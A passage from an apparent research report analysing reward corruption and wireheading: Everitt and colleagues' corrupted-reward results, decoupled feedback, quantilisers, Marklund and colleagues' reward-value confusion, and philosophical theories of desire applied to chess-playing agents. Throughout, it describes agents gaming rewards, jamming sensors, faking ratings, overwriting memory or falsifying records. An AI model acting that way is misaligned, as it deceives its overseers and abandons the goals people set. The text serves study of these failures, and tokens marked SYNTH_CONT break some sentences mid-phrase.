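Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version of the difficulty. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, and add a corruption function, c, for each state s:

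observed reward in s = c(true reward in s).

Where everything works, c leaves the reward unchanged. A house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, in which case c turns every reward there into 1. The true reward is whatever the designers intended, so the model covers gaming as well as tampering. For example, an agent in one boat-racing game got high observed rewards by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

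Regret is the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a state worth r in the first world is worth 1 - r in the mirror. The mirror's corruption function undoes the reversal before doing whatever the original one did, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of g over t steps in the first world, it collects t - g in the mirror. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the first world. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror is then t - m, so the agent's regrets are

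M - g in the first world, and (t - m) - (t - g) = g - m in the mirror.

The two regrets add up to M - m, so the larger is at least half of M - m. For example, suppose a robot could collect anything from 0 to 10. If it collects 8, its regret is 2 in the first world and 8 in the mirror. Collecting 5 keeps the larger regret as small as possible, with a regret of 5 in both worlds.

An agent in this position can't tell whether the shower is wonderful and cakes are a trap, or the reverse. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues don't find this surprising, since unlimited corruption breaks any connection between observed and true reward. Their second negative result is more troubling for the designs in this report, because it holds even when at most two states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. In the worst case, with 100 states that might be corrupt,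 an agent that maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence still loses 0.99 of a possible 1 in true reward on every step.

This happens because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state. After visiting them all, it settles on a favourite. In another world that produces identical observations, the favourite's true reward is almost 0, and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The observed reward needs to be corrupt in only those two states. This is a worst case, and an agent whose prior rightly treats such worlds as unlikely can do well on average. But Everitt and colleagues conclude that treating reward as evidence is not a fail-safe solution to corrupt reward.

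### Feedback about somewhere else

Their solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. The robot could leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is good, so it wouldn't have to rely on a sensor that fails in the shower.

Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is. Now suppose the agent receives a report of both states' rewards in each state, and both reports are (0, 1). Any other rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent can be sure of (0, 1).

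If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward as long as it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case it takes a majority vote. With two corrupt states, five viewpoints are enough, since at least three must be right. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward will then shrink to zero over time.

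Everitt and colleagues think that stories could meet this condition, because an agent can hear a story about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations that the agent receives back in the laboratory could also meet it. The condition requires the errors to depend on where the agent is. If the evaluators share a bias, or every channel is corrupt in the same way, the majority will be wrong.

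Decoupled feedback can also count against the camera hypothesis. Someone could tell the agent, before it acts, that a plan to cover the lens with a card is worth nothing, but the camera hypothesis predicts a high rating. However, the rating is itself a signal, and the agent could revise its hypothesis so that the ratings it receives are what matters. Cohen makes a similar point about a button that designers press to mark a reward as wrong. The camera hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is a little more complicated but still fits all the data. The learnability theorem avoids this regress by assuming that most reports are true, including reports about states in which the agent has faked its ratings.

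When such feedback is unavailable, randomness can limit the damage. A quantilising agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If the agent can stay in any state, high rewards are common, and at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. Random choice helps here because good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

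### Learning from behaviour instead of reward

Cohen thinks the same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from her actions. The agent sees a record of human actions on some machine. The person may have chosen those actions because they do good and avoid harm, or because they reliably cause human-like actions to be entered into the machine. An agent that believed the second explanation would seize the machine to keep such entries coming. Cohen allows that an agent may find this explanation less plausible from the start than the corresponding hypothesis about reward.

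Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL, section 4) fails. There are two states, and in the second the agent always perceives the human as trying to stay. She may want to stay but manage it only half the time, or she may be trying to leave and succeeding half the time while the agent misreads her. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent considers misreading less likely, it will keep them both in the second state forever, even if she hates it. Because this case is harder to construct than one for ordinary reinforcement learning, Everitt and colleagues suggest that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

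### Means and ends

Feedback can be ambiguous even when every channel works. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a common way of learning rewards from choices confuses these two motives.

In this method, a person compares short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that she prefers the clip with the higher total reward. People also care about where a clip is heading. A chess player shown two openings will favour the one that leaves a better position, though nobody has won yet. Marklund and colleagues therefore model her as scoring a clip by

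(sum of rewards in the clip) + V(final state),

where V is the value of a state, meaning the reward she expects to follow from it, measured relative to the long-run average.

If every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, the starting state's reward cancels, and her choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The algorithm instead attributes her choice to the rewards of those states. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. The learned reward therefore counts everything that is useful to her as something she wants for its own sake.

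A three-state example shows how much harm this can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability, ε, of reaching an instrumental state, where the reward is -1. From there it can move to a terminal state with reward M and then return to the common state, or it can stay and receive -1 again at every step. Its best average reward is ε(M - 1)/(1 + 2ε), which is about 0.97 if ε is 0.01 and M is 100.

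With those numbers, the instrumental state's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, and the terminal state's is about 99 higher. If the algorithm treats these values as rewards, the agent can get 97 a step by staying in the instrumental state, while cycling through all three states would give it only about 2. So the agent stays there, where its true reward is -1 a step, the worst possible.

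Even partial confusion of reward with value can cause this failure. Marklund and colleagues consider a learned reward that mixes the two, (1 - β) × reward + β × value. They prove that for any positive minimum on β, however small, the best policy for the learned reward earns -1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the numerical example, a β of just over 0.02 is enough.

Marklund and colleagues ran no experiments, but they point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues that trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. This fits the two conditions Marklund and colleagues identify as dangerous, because the real goal is hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding step towards it is easy to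 repeat. However, their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and they warn that real learned rewards are unlikely to be such a neat mixture.

An earlier paper, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), offers a remedy in which the algorithm learns two functions from a person's choices, one for reward and one for value. In the paper's example, someone wants a robot to reach some treasure on a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, near the treasure. She therefore prefers clips in which it heads left. An algorithm that assumed her beliefs were correct would infer that she likes the left edge. The two-function algorithm can assign a high value to the left edge and still assign the reward to the treasure.

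They prove that if a reward function and a value function together reproduce all her preferences between clips, then the reward function alone captures what she wants in the long run, even if her beliefs about the world are false. The proof assumes that some reward function expresses her goals, and that she compares clips by the futures she imagines after them, using one consistent picture of how the world works. In simulations, the method recovered the reward function from choices based on mistaken beliefs.

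The method also needs the right comparisons. If two clips end in the same state, the value of that state cancels, and her choice reveals something about the rewards along the way. The single-step comparisons described above reveal only values, so even an algorithm with the correct model of her choices couldn't infer her goals from them without also knowing what she believes will happen next.

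## What settles which outcome would satisfy a desire?

Evidence about a goal can be ambiguous, as section 5 showed, even if the goal is definite. Philosophers of mind ask what makes a goal definite. If someone wants chocolate, some fact must make this a desire for chocolate rather than for the taste of chocolate or the belief that she is eating some. Many philosophers try to state that fact in terms of causes and behaviour alone, since an explanation of what a desire is about shouldn't assume that other mental states are already about things.

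### Beliefs that make actions succeed

One approach, called success semantics, begins with beliefs. In 1927, Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar is poisonous if its actions are useful exactly when those caterpillars are poisonous. In 1990, Jamie Whyte extended this idea to all beliefs. On Whyte's theory, a belief that P is a state that combines with an agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P were true.

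*Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) describes a man who wants exactly one desk in his room and turns down a friend's offer of a desk. Refusing gives him what he wants only if the room already contains a desk, so the state that led him to refuse is a belief that there is a desk in his room.

But suppose he wanted no desks at all. Refusing would then give him what he wanted only if the room was empty, so the same state would be a belief that the room was empty. We can't use the theory to work out what he believes until something else settles what he wants.

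We could define desires in the same way as beliefs. A desire for an outcome would then be a state that combines with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about the outcome if those beliefs were true. This is plausible, but the two definitions together are circular, because we need to know the agent's desires to work out its beliefs and vice versa.

### Desires that cease when they succeed

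Whyte tried to break the circle in 1991 by finding some desires whose objects don't depend on beliefs. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs the proposal as a rule. An outcome G satisfies a desire D if and only if

1. D causes some action A, A causes G, and G makes D go away, and
2. the end of D makes D more likely to cause A in future.

For example, a craving for chocolate makes someone go to the fridge, where she finds some and eats it. The craving stops, and she is more likely to go to the fridge the next time she craves chocolate. The rule identifies getting chocolate as the object of her craving without mentioning any beliefs.

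The second condition is there because things other than success can end a desire. A glass of sour milk can end hunger, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. But drinking sour milk doesn't encourage anyone to drink more of it the next time they are hungry.

Whyte recognised that the rule still gives wrong answers in both directions. If a friend secretly slips some cherries into a woman's bag, she has the cherries she wanted, but she goes on wanting them and learns nothing about how to get more. A convincing imitation can end her desire for real cherries and lead her to return to the same shop.

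Whyte therefore added that the rule applies under normal conditions. By this he meant that the outcome must go on having both effects however much the agent's senses improved. With better senses, the woman would notice the cherries in her bag and reject the imitations. Defining "normal" as the conditions in which a desire goes away exactly when it is fulfilled would assume what the rule is meant to explain. Defining it as the usual conditions would also fail, because in some places most of the cherries might be fake.

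Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't say what counts as an improvement in an agent's senses without knowing what the agent wants. Whyte could reply that better senses are simply those that can distinguish more things. But an ability to distinguish subatomic particles has nothing to do with wanting cherries, and we seem to need to know what the woman wants to say which distinctions matter. Better senses could also change her desires. With a finer palate, she might find cherries she now enjoys slightly too acidic and reject them, but that wouldn't show that she had never wanted cherries like those.

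### Wanting to be cremated

Some desires can't end as a result of being satisfied. A woman who wants to be cremated will be dead when it happens, so her cremation can't end her desire. The same is true if she wants her distant descendants to prosper. Whyte's rule covers only what he calls basic desires, and he hoped to explain the content of other desires in stages. Basic desires would settle the content of the beliefs that combine with them to cause action, and those beliefs would settle the content of further desires.

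Chandler argues that this can't work. Suppose the rule has shown that one of the woman's desires is for chocolate, and that this desire combines with a certain belief to send her to the corner shop. If the belief never combines with any other desire, we can't use its meaning to work out what her other desires are for. Suppose instead that it also combines with her desire for cremation, and sends her to the shop for a stamp to post her instructions. Whyte defines a belief's truth condition as whatever would make the actions it causes fulfil any desire it combines with. So to find out what the belief means, we would already need to know what would fulfil her desire for cremation.

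We could try to solve for all her beliefs and desires at once. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, describes a similar method for beliefs that treats each action as one of a set of simultaneous equations. But the case of the man who refused the desk shows that such equations can have more than one solution.

### Starting from sensations

Shojaeenejad keeps Whyte's rule but applies it to simpler "immediate desires", which are for states of the agent herself, such as a chocolate-like taste. Whyte's problem cases then disappear, because an imitation that tastes right gives her what this desire was for, and nobody can give her a taste without her tasting it.

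More complex desires and beliefs come in levels. The first beliefs get their content from immediate desires, the next desires get theirs from those beliefs, and so on. This avoids Chandler's dilemma, because the content of the beliefs at each level depends only on the desires at that level.

However, the theory now rests entirely on the agent's own experiences. Real and imitation chocolate that taste the same satisfy every immediate desire equally well, so the theory has to explain how anyone comes to want real chocolate in particular. Without that explanation, it accounts for desires for experiences much better than for desires about the rest of the world.

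Another problem is that true beliefs don't guarantee success. In Nanay's example, someone knows the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard but fails to get them because it is locked. Whyte replies that people who act also believe that nothing will stop them. Nanay answers that acting only requires them not to believe that something will. If we instead define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

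Nanay therefore limits the theory to the simple states that directly guide action, such as a perception of where a cup is. If correct, these states make success more likely but don't guarantee it. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that unforeseen obstacles defeat this version too. Countless things might go wrong when someone tries to drink from a flask. For example, the flask might have a hole, its cap might be stuck, or the water might be undrinkable.

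### What the agent tends to bring about

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. The object of a desire is then what you would tend to bring about if your beliefs were true.

This can count too much as desire. A nervous tennis player might believe that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and the thought might make him serve that way, although he doesn't want to double fault. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but takes no pleasure in it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition but doesn't seem to have the desire. Chandler adds that if our beliefs are true, our actions often bring about far more than we care about. For example, people reliably let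 out some cold air when they open the fridge, but that isn't why they open it.

The theory can also leave out outcomes that would satisfy a desire. People can wish that they had never been born, or that a committee would decide in their favour whatever they do, and no action could bring these things about. Defenders can reply that these are wishes rather than desires. But even if so, the theory takes the content of beliefs for granted, so it doesn't break Whyte's circle by itself.

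### What the desire is for

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau appeal to functions instead of dispositions. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if a particular heart fails to, and a desire can likewise have the function of producing a result that it never produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that supporters of such theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. This deals with the tennis player, because causing double faults isn't the function of a belief about them.

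It is hard to say which of a desire's results is its function. Hunger made our ancestors eat, eating nourished them, and nourishment helped them have children. Selection favoured hunger because of the whole chain, but a hungry person wants to eat, not to have children. Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, calls the standard version of this approach deeply problematic and proposes an alternative meant to give each desire a definite object. A theory based on history also implies that an exact copy of a person, created by chance in a lightning strike, would have no desires.

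Fred Dretske bases his theory on learning within an animal's own life. On this view, a desire determines which results will reward the animal and so strengthen the behaviour that led to them. Chandler considers this similar to Whyte's rule.

These theories also bear on a question from section 2, about an agent whose designers wanted it to keep John Smith healthy. Suppose that one variable in the agent's model has always matched both Smith's health and his medical record. If the agent would falsify the record when it no longer matched his health, a dispositional theory suggests that the agent's goal concerned the record. A functional theory could say that the goal concerned Smith's health, because that is what the designers chose the variable for, and that the agent would be malfunctioning when it falsified the record. So on the functional theory, a variable can refer to Smith's health without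 making the agent look after him.

### Desire as a kind of learning

Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, developed Dretske's idea into a full theory of desire. They hold that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning something that triggers reward-based learning. In one of their examples, Juan is learning to dance and steps back as his partner approaches. She smiles, and his brain releases a positive learning signal that makes the step more likely next time. On their theory, Juan wants her to smile, probably because he wants the approval it expresses.

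Juan can have this desire while he is asleep, because it depends on his reward system being organised so that perceiving a smile would help to produce a learning signal. An awkward consequence is that a creature that could neither act nor feel would have desires as long as it could represent things and learn from them in this way.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts the approach but argues that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. This system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, as the learning rule in section 1 does. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with what the system treats as a reward when it arrives, while Pober identifies it with what the system predicts will be rewarding.

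Pober illustrates the problem with Marge, who has never eaten frogs' legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along, because her reward system was already set up to treat them as a reward.

The choice also affects how we judge addicts, whose reward systems consistently overestimate how rewarding their drug will be. Suppose an addict's reward system predicts a reward of 10 from a drug and receives 4. Arpaly and Schroeder would measure the desire by the 4. They argue that addictive behaviour comes from the faulty prediction and not from what the addict wants, which reduces the addict's responsibility. On Pober's theory, the prediction of 10 is the desire, so this argument fails.

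### The rat and the lever

Section 1 mentioned rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains. Suppose a rat presses a lever, and each press sends a current into its reward circuit. The rat may have got what it wanted, or only a false sign that it had.

Whyte's rule requires that whatever satisfies a desire both strengthen the habit that led to it and make the desire go away. The current clearly strengthens the rat's habit of pressing, but the rat keeps pressing, which suggests that the desire remains. Whyte could still conclude that the rat got what it wanted if each pulse ends one urge and another soon follows. He could conclude that it got only a false sign if he showed that the electrode makes conditions abnormal. His test makes this difficult to show, because sharper senses would expose a fake cherry but might make no difference when a current bypasses the senses.

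For Shojaeenejad, whether the current satisfies the rat's desire depends on what the current feels like. If it produces the experience the rat had an urge for, the rat has got what it wanted, even though nothing outside its skull has changed. If the rat wanted the experience of eating and the current feels like something else, the current has only distracted it from its hunger.

To apply a dispositional theory, we need to know what the rat believes. If it presses because it expects food, it wants food and hasn't got it, whereas if it expects only the stimulation, it wants the stimulation and has got it. The rats neglected food, which favours the view that they wanted the stimulation, but they might also have been pressing out of habit, like the man with the radios.

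If functions come from evolution, the natural answer is that the rat received a false sign. Its reward circuit helped its ancestors by leading them to things like food and water, not electric currents. A functional theory can give the other answer only if it adds that learning also creates functions. The current has trained this rat to press, so the rat may have acquired a new desire whose function is to produce the current.

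Arpaly and Schroeder's theory also suggests a false sign, at least at first. The current triggers the learning signal directly, so the rat learns as if it had received a reward, without having perceived anything it wants. Schroeder's theory of pleasure suggests the same. As quoted in *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, it holds that to be pleased is to represent a net increase in desire satisfaction, compared with what was expected. If the current pleases a rat whose desires are no closer to fulfilment, its pleasure is inaccurate. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory gives the other answer only if the rat's reward system has come to treat the stimulation itself as a reward. Pober's version requires only that the reward system predict that pressing the lever will be rewarding, which it would soon learn to do.

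The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that pleasure is separate from the reward system's release of dopamine. Rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through that system. This evidence weakens the objection that all the rat ever wanted was pleasure, which the current delivers directly if, as Carolyn Morillo argues, pleasure is that release of dopamine.

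The two answers are compatible if the rat has more than one desire. It can want food, which the current doesn't provide, and also have learned to want the current. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that there are several distinct concepts of satisfaction, so the question may be ambiguous even for a single desire. But anyone who says the current is a false sign must hold that it is a sign of something else the rat wants, and must say what makes it true that the rat wants this other thing when its behaviour suggests otherwise.

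### Learning what one values

Section 1 introduced the proposal that human reward is evidence about our own values. Its defenders point out that people often talk as if they could be wrong about what they value. Someone might say that she thought she wanted a certain career but found it dull when she tried it, or that she had been following other people's expectations instead of her own values.

In one example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys the taste, so she concludes that escamoles are good. She then learns that they are ant larvae, and her disgust lowers her opinion of them. When someone tells her that they are healthy, her opinion rises again without any new reward, because she already values health. Finally, she realizes that any insect in her mouth would disgust her, so her disgust is weak evidence about whether she values escamoles, and she partly ignores it.

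This last step is an ordinary inference called explaining away. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each had an independent 1/2 chance of wetting the pavement overnight. If the pavement is wet, the probability that it rained is 2/3. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability falls back to 1/2, because the sprinkler already explains the water. Someone who knew that an electrode was causing her pleasure could discount it in the same way, just as one can discount the optical illusion in section 1.

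The comparison is weak in one respect, because rain exists whether or not anyone infers it, and a goal might not. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* describes a similar puzzle, the "paradox of reward". A video game awards points, but an animal gets no such number from its environment, so its brain has to work out the reward from sights, tastes and other sensations. Haas describes two ways it might do this. Evolved mechanisms might convert some sensations into pleasure, or the brain might measure how far a person is from goals she has set for herself, such as getting married. Reward would be evidence about existing goals in the second case, but in the first it might show only what the mechanisms respond to.

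The proposal's defenders say only that people reason as if they had real values to discover. They compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. No real apple exists, but viewers can still learn about the one on the screen, and if half the picture turns blue, they will conclude that the television is faulty. A critic replies that if there is no real apple, nothing makes that conclusion correct. Suppose singing feels meaningless to someone while she is ill. She could decide that the illness is distorting her rewards, or that she values singing only when she is well, and no further evidence could show which is correct. The defenders accept that some uncertainty may never go away, but say that this is true of many useful ideas about the world.

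The objection reported in section 1 is that values simply change. If someone tries escamoles and likes them, it is hard to see what would make it true that she had liked them all along. The critic compares growing up to wine maturing in a barrel, which becomes something new instead of revealing what it always was. People also talk this way about themselves when they say they used to care deeply about something and no longer do. The defenders agree that values can change, so the dispute is about which cases count as discoveries.

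The answer may depend on which theory of desire is right. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge's first taste of frogs' legs showed her that she already wanted them, whereas on Pober's, she began to want them only once her reward system had learned to expect that she would enjoy them.

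## Do these designs have goals that only outcomes satisfy?

We can apply the theories of desire in section 6 to four agents playing chess: the reward maximiser of section 1, the utility agent of section 2 (with a utility function that depends only on the board), the constrained VRL agent of section 3 and the direct learner of section 4 (with its rewards as data).

An agent can win without being rewarded, or be rewarded without winning, when equipment fails. Suppose the agent wins one game, but a loose wire stops the judge's message and no reward arrives. In another game, the agent loses, but the sensor jams and reports a 1. The agent neither caused nor foresaw these faults. Only the first game satisfies the agent if its goal is to win, and only the second does if its goal is reward. The utility agent doesn't use rewards, so it treats the message as just another observation.

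### Four theories and four agents

The table shows what four theories imply about the four agents. Three of the theories come from section 6. The fourth, from Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), ties goals to a history of learning from feedback. None of these philosophers discusses the four agents, so the table extends their theories in ways they might dispute.

| What fixes the goal | Reward maximiser | Utility agent | Constrained VRL agent | Direct learner |
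|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent tends to bring about | Reward | Winning | Either fits | Winning |
| What its designers built it to do | Winning | Winning | Winning | Winning |
| What triggers its reward-based learning (Arpaly and Schroeder) | Reward | No goal | No goal | No goal |
| What its learning promotes (Butlin) | Reward | No goal | Reward | No goal |

On a dispositional theory, an agent's goals are what it would bring about if its beliefs were true. The reward maximiser would rig its sensor, and the utility agent would play to win. The direct learner would also play to win, because that is what the judge wants. The constrained VRL agent is harder to classify. Every action it is allowed to take has equal expected reward and expected utility, so its choices fit both maximising reward and maximising utility.

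If a goal is whatever the designers built the agent to pursue, all four agents aim to win, and a reward maximiser that rigs its sensor is malfunctioning. On this theory, agents easily qualify as having outcome-directed goals, but knowing those goals doesn't help us predict what the agents will do. The theory also has the same problem as the hunger example in section 6. The designers wanted the reward maximiser to seek reward so that it would win, so the theory needs a way to determine whether its goal is reward or winning.

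On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, only the reward maximiser has a goal, and only if it learns by reinforcement. The other three designs may revise their beliefs, but no reward signal strengthens their behaviour. The reward maximiser learns from the number it receives, whatever produced it, so its goal is the number. The judge sits outside the agent, and the agent can cut the judge off. This counts against the objection that the judge is part of the agent's reward system, which would mean that the agent treats winning as the reward.

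For Butlin, a system has goals if it has learned to choose outputs that lead to better feedback later. One example is a program that learned to play Atari games from changes in the score, including moves that earned nothing at once but made high scores possible later. An image classifier doesn't qualify, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin also excludes systems that choose repeatedly among slot machines, because their choices don't change the situation they face next, and planners that receive a finished model from their programmers.

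Everitt and Hutter define agents that act only once, which would have no goals on this theory, so the table assumes versions that learn over many games. Even those versions of the utility agent and the direct learner don't qualify as having goals, because neither learns to promote any form of feedback. This seems wrong for a utility agent that has learned how chess works and plans ten moves ahead. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learners that search forward through a model can act for reasons. If the theory let an agent's own utility function measure its success, the utility agent would qualify too, and its goal would be whatever that function is about.

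Even if the reward hypothesis from section 1 is true, it doesn't settle the question about the two games. Someone who accepts the hypothesis, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call one of three dogmas that have shaped the field, might say that all four agents have reward as their goal. But we could call the utility agent's u(s) a reward, and a jammed sensor would still leave u(s) unchanged.

### A utility function reads a model

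The utility agent can apply its utility function only to a representation of the world, though it looks like the clearest case of an agent that wants to win because its formula includes only states of the world. Everitt and Hutter define the function over "(internal representations of)" the state. Hibbard makes the distinction more explicit by marking the model's variables with accents, and he notes that the utility function in his first example refers to the variable in the model, not the one in the environment. He writes that utility would ideally depend on the actual environment, but that this is impossible.

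An agent can use its model to decide what to do without having a goal about the model. The woman in section 1 had to use a thought about the letter to decide what to do, but she wanted the letter itself. Whether the agent's goal is about its model depends on how it uses the model to score the future.

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that it has given checkmate. If it stops now and is wrong, it will lose on time, so stopping is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-1) = 0.8. It can also look again and, if the game isn't over, play on with an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Or it can overwrite its memory so that the position reads "won", and stop.

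An agent that uses its present model to predict the board values overwriting its memory at 0.8, because overwriting does not change the board, and it looks again instead. An agent that scores what its memory will later contain values overwriting at 1, so it overwrites. Both agents' utility functions depend on a model, but only the first agent can have winning as its goal.

Hibbard proves a related result about agents that can rewrite themselves. His agent judges every possible change by its current utility function, so it never replaces that function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that nothing in its environment can read or alter its program.

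The example also shows why an agent can have an outcome-directed goal only if it can be wrong about whether it has achieved it. If anything the agent recorded as a win counted as a win, it could never be wrong about having won, and its goal would be to record wins rather than to win.

### What makes the variable about the board

An agent that predicts the board correctly might still have a variable that means something else. Alignment researchers call this the pointers problem, which is the question of what connects a chair in an agent's model to a real chair.

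Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses a standard example from philosophy in which a frog snaps at a small metal ball. The frog made a mistake if its brain state meant "fly", but was right if it meant "small dark flying thing" or "spot on the retina". The same question arises for a chess agent whose camera is pointed at a photograph of a checkmate. The agent is mistaken if its variable stands for the position on the board, but not if it stands for the picture.

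Petersen suggests, following Daniel Dennett, that the more ways an agent has of sensing and responding to the world, the fewer plausible interpretations there are of its goal. A frog that uses heat, smell and hearing as well as sight, and moves to a better pond when it keeps catching metal balls, is more plausibly hunting flies. Likewise, if a chess agent could see the board, feel the pieces and hear the judge, and investigated when these disagreed, it would be hard to interpret its variable as standing for a camera image.

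Fred Dretske raised a difficulty for this approach. If the agent has a fixed list of ways to detect a win, its variable could stand for "looks, feels or sounds like a win". Dretske answered that if the agent can keep learning new ways to tell who has won, its variable will still match the position on the board but won't match any fixed list.

Petersen proposes giving goals content in a similar way, by combining several simple rewards. A machine meant to make paperclips might get reward for the sight of paperclips, the feel of wire going in and the tinkle of clips landing on a pile. Together, these rewards are better evidence than any one alone that the goal is to make paperclips. But if all three signals pass through one computer, a capable machine could fake all of them as easily as one. Petersen recognises this danger. Evolution gave people many rewards that tend to lead to reproduction,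 and people have found ways to enjoy them without reproducing.

### How the matching goes wrong

Section 2 mentioned specifications that match either nothing or several things in the agent's model. A more troubling failure is a wrong match that looks perfect. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes an example in which a system is supposed to build bridges. The system learns a model of the world just by predicting well, then learns from labelled examples which states of the model count as building a bridge.

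This has advantages over learning from camera images. If someone plays a video of a bridge in front of the camera, the model should represent a video rather than a bridge, so the system can reject it on that basis. If the model changes, the system can relearn the rule from the same examples, which would avoid the time-inconsistency described in section 2.

But people have to label the examples. The rule "a situation that people recorded and labelled as building a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as the intended rule, and better if any labels are wrong. Adding examples of fake bridges doesn't help, because people label those too. For the chess agent, "won" might come to mean "entered in the training records as won". *Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests asking people to judge examples from imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. The system would first have to explain its model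 in terms people understand, which is also a hard problem.

Petersen suspects that utility agents are also prone to wishful thinking. An agent can't represent the world in full detail, so it has to learn which details to keep. If it judges this by how well it is achieving its goals, it may learn simplifications that only make it look successful. For example, a chess agent that ignored the colour of the pieces couldn't tell giving checkmate from receiving it.

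Hibbard's design has a partial defence that Petersen doesn't discuss. The agent selects its model without considering utility, so it can't adopt a model just because that model makes its results look good. However, the chosen model may leave out a detail that matters only to the goal. Keeping the model separate from the goal may also be harder than it sounds. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) explores the possibility that an agent's way of representing states and its sense of which states are desirable both emerge from its goal. A model that formed in this way would already depend on the goal.

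### Two readings of the constrained VRL agent

The constrained VRL agent gives conflicting answers even about a single game. In the example in section 3, the agent is 2/3 confident that the judge dislikes losses and 1/3 confident that the judge likes them. It loses, and the jammed sensor reports a 1.

- To the judge, the loss is worth -1.
- By the beliefs the agent held before the reward, which the no-wireheading theorem uses, it is worth -1/3.
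- By the beliefs the agent holds after the reward, which the VRL formula uses, it is worth 1.

The VRL formula may give no answer in the game where the agent wins but receives a reward of 0. If every function in the pool assigns a win either 1 or -1, none of them fits that reward.

One reason to say that this agent wants reward is that, without the constraint, it would lose on purpose and jam its own sensor, while a utility agent with the same options would not. The constraint removes some of its options but doesn't change how it ranks them, just as a runner who wants a medal but refuses to take drugs still wants the medal. And when an accident delivers the reward without any forbidden action, as in the game above, the result is a complete success by the agent's own formula.

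One can argue that the constrained agent wants good outcomes because the constraint is part of its design, and an agent without the constraint is a different agent. Under dispositional theories, what an agent wants depends on what it would do in other situations, not on what would be left if someone removed part of it. Everitt and Hutter hold that the constrained agent avoids wireheading in the same sense as the utility agent.

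On this reading, the jammed sensor gives the agent false evidence about the judge. The agent knows that it lost but wrongly concludes that the judge likes losses. In later games it would try to lose, which is a mistaken goal but still a goal about the board.

Petersen calls the unconstrained version of this fault "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. People do it when they adjust what they want to fit what they believe they can get, like the fox that decided the grapes were sour. Everitt and Hutter's unconstrained agent does it by arranging to learn that it should want something easy.

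The agent uses one quantity to rank actions and another to rule them out, and both help determine what it does, so neither reading is complete. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that, even for agents like us, identifying values with explicit representations of either expected value or reward is incomplete.

Still, the reward reading better predicts how this agent fails. Section 3 showed that a slightly inaccurate consistency test would lead it to prefer a faulty sensor. The outcome reading gives no reason to expect that, since an agent that wanted to win would gain nothing from the fault. Both readings predict the agent's behavior equally well while the test works perfectly.

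### Does the name "intended reward" do anything?

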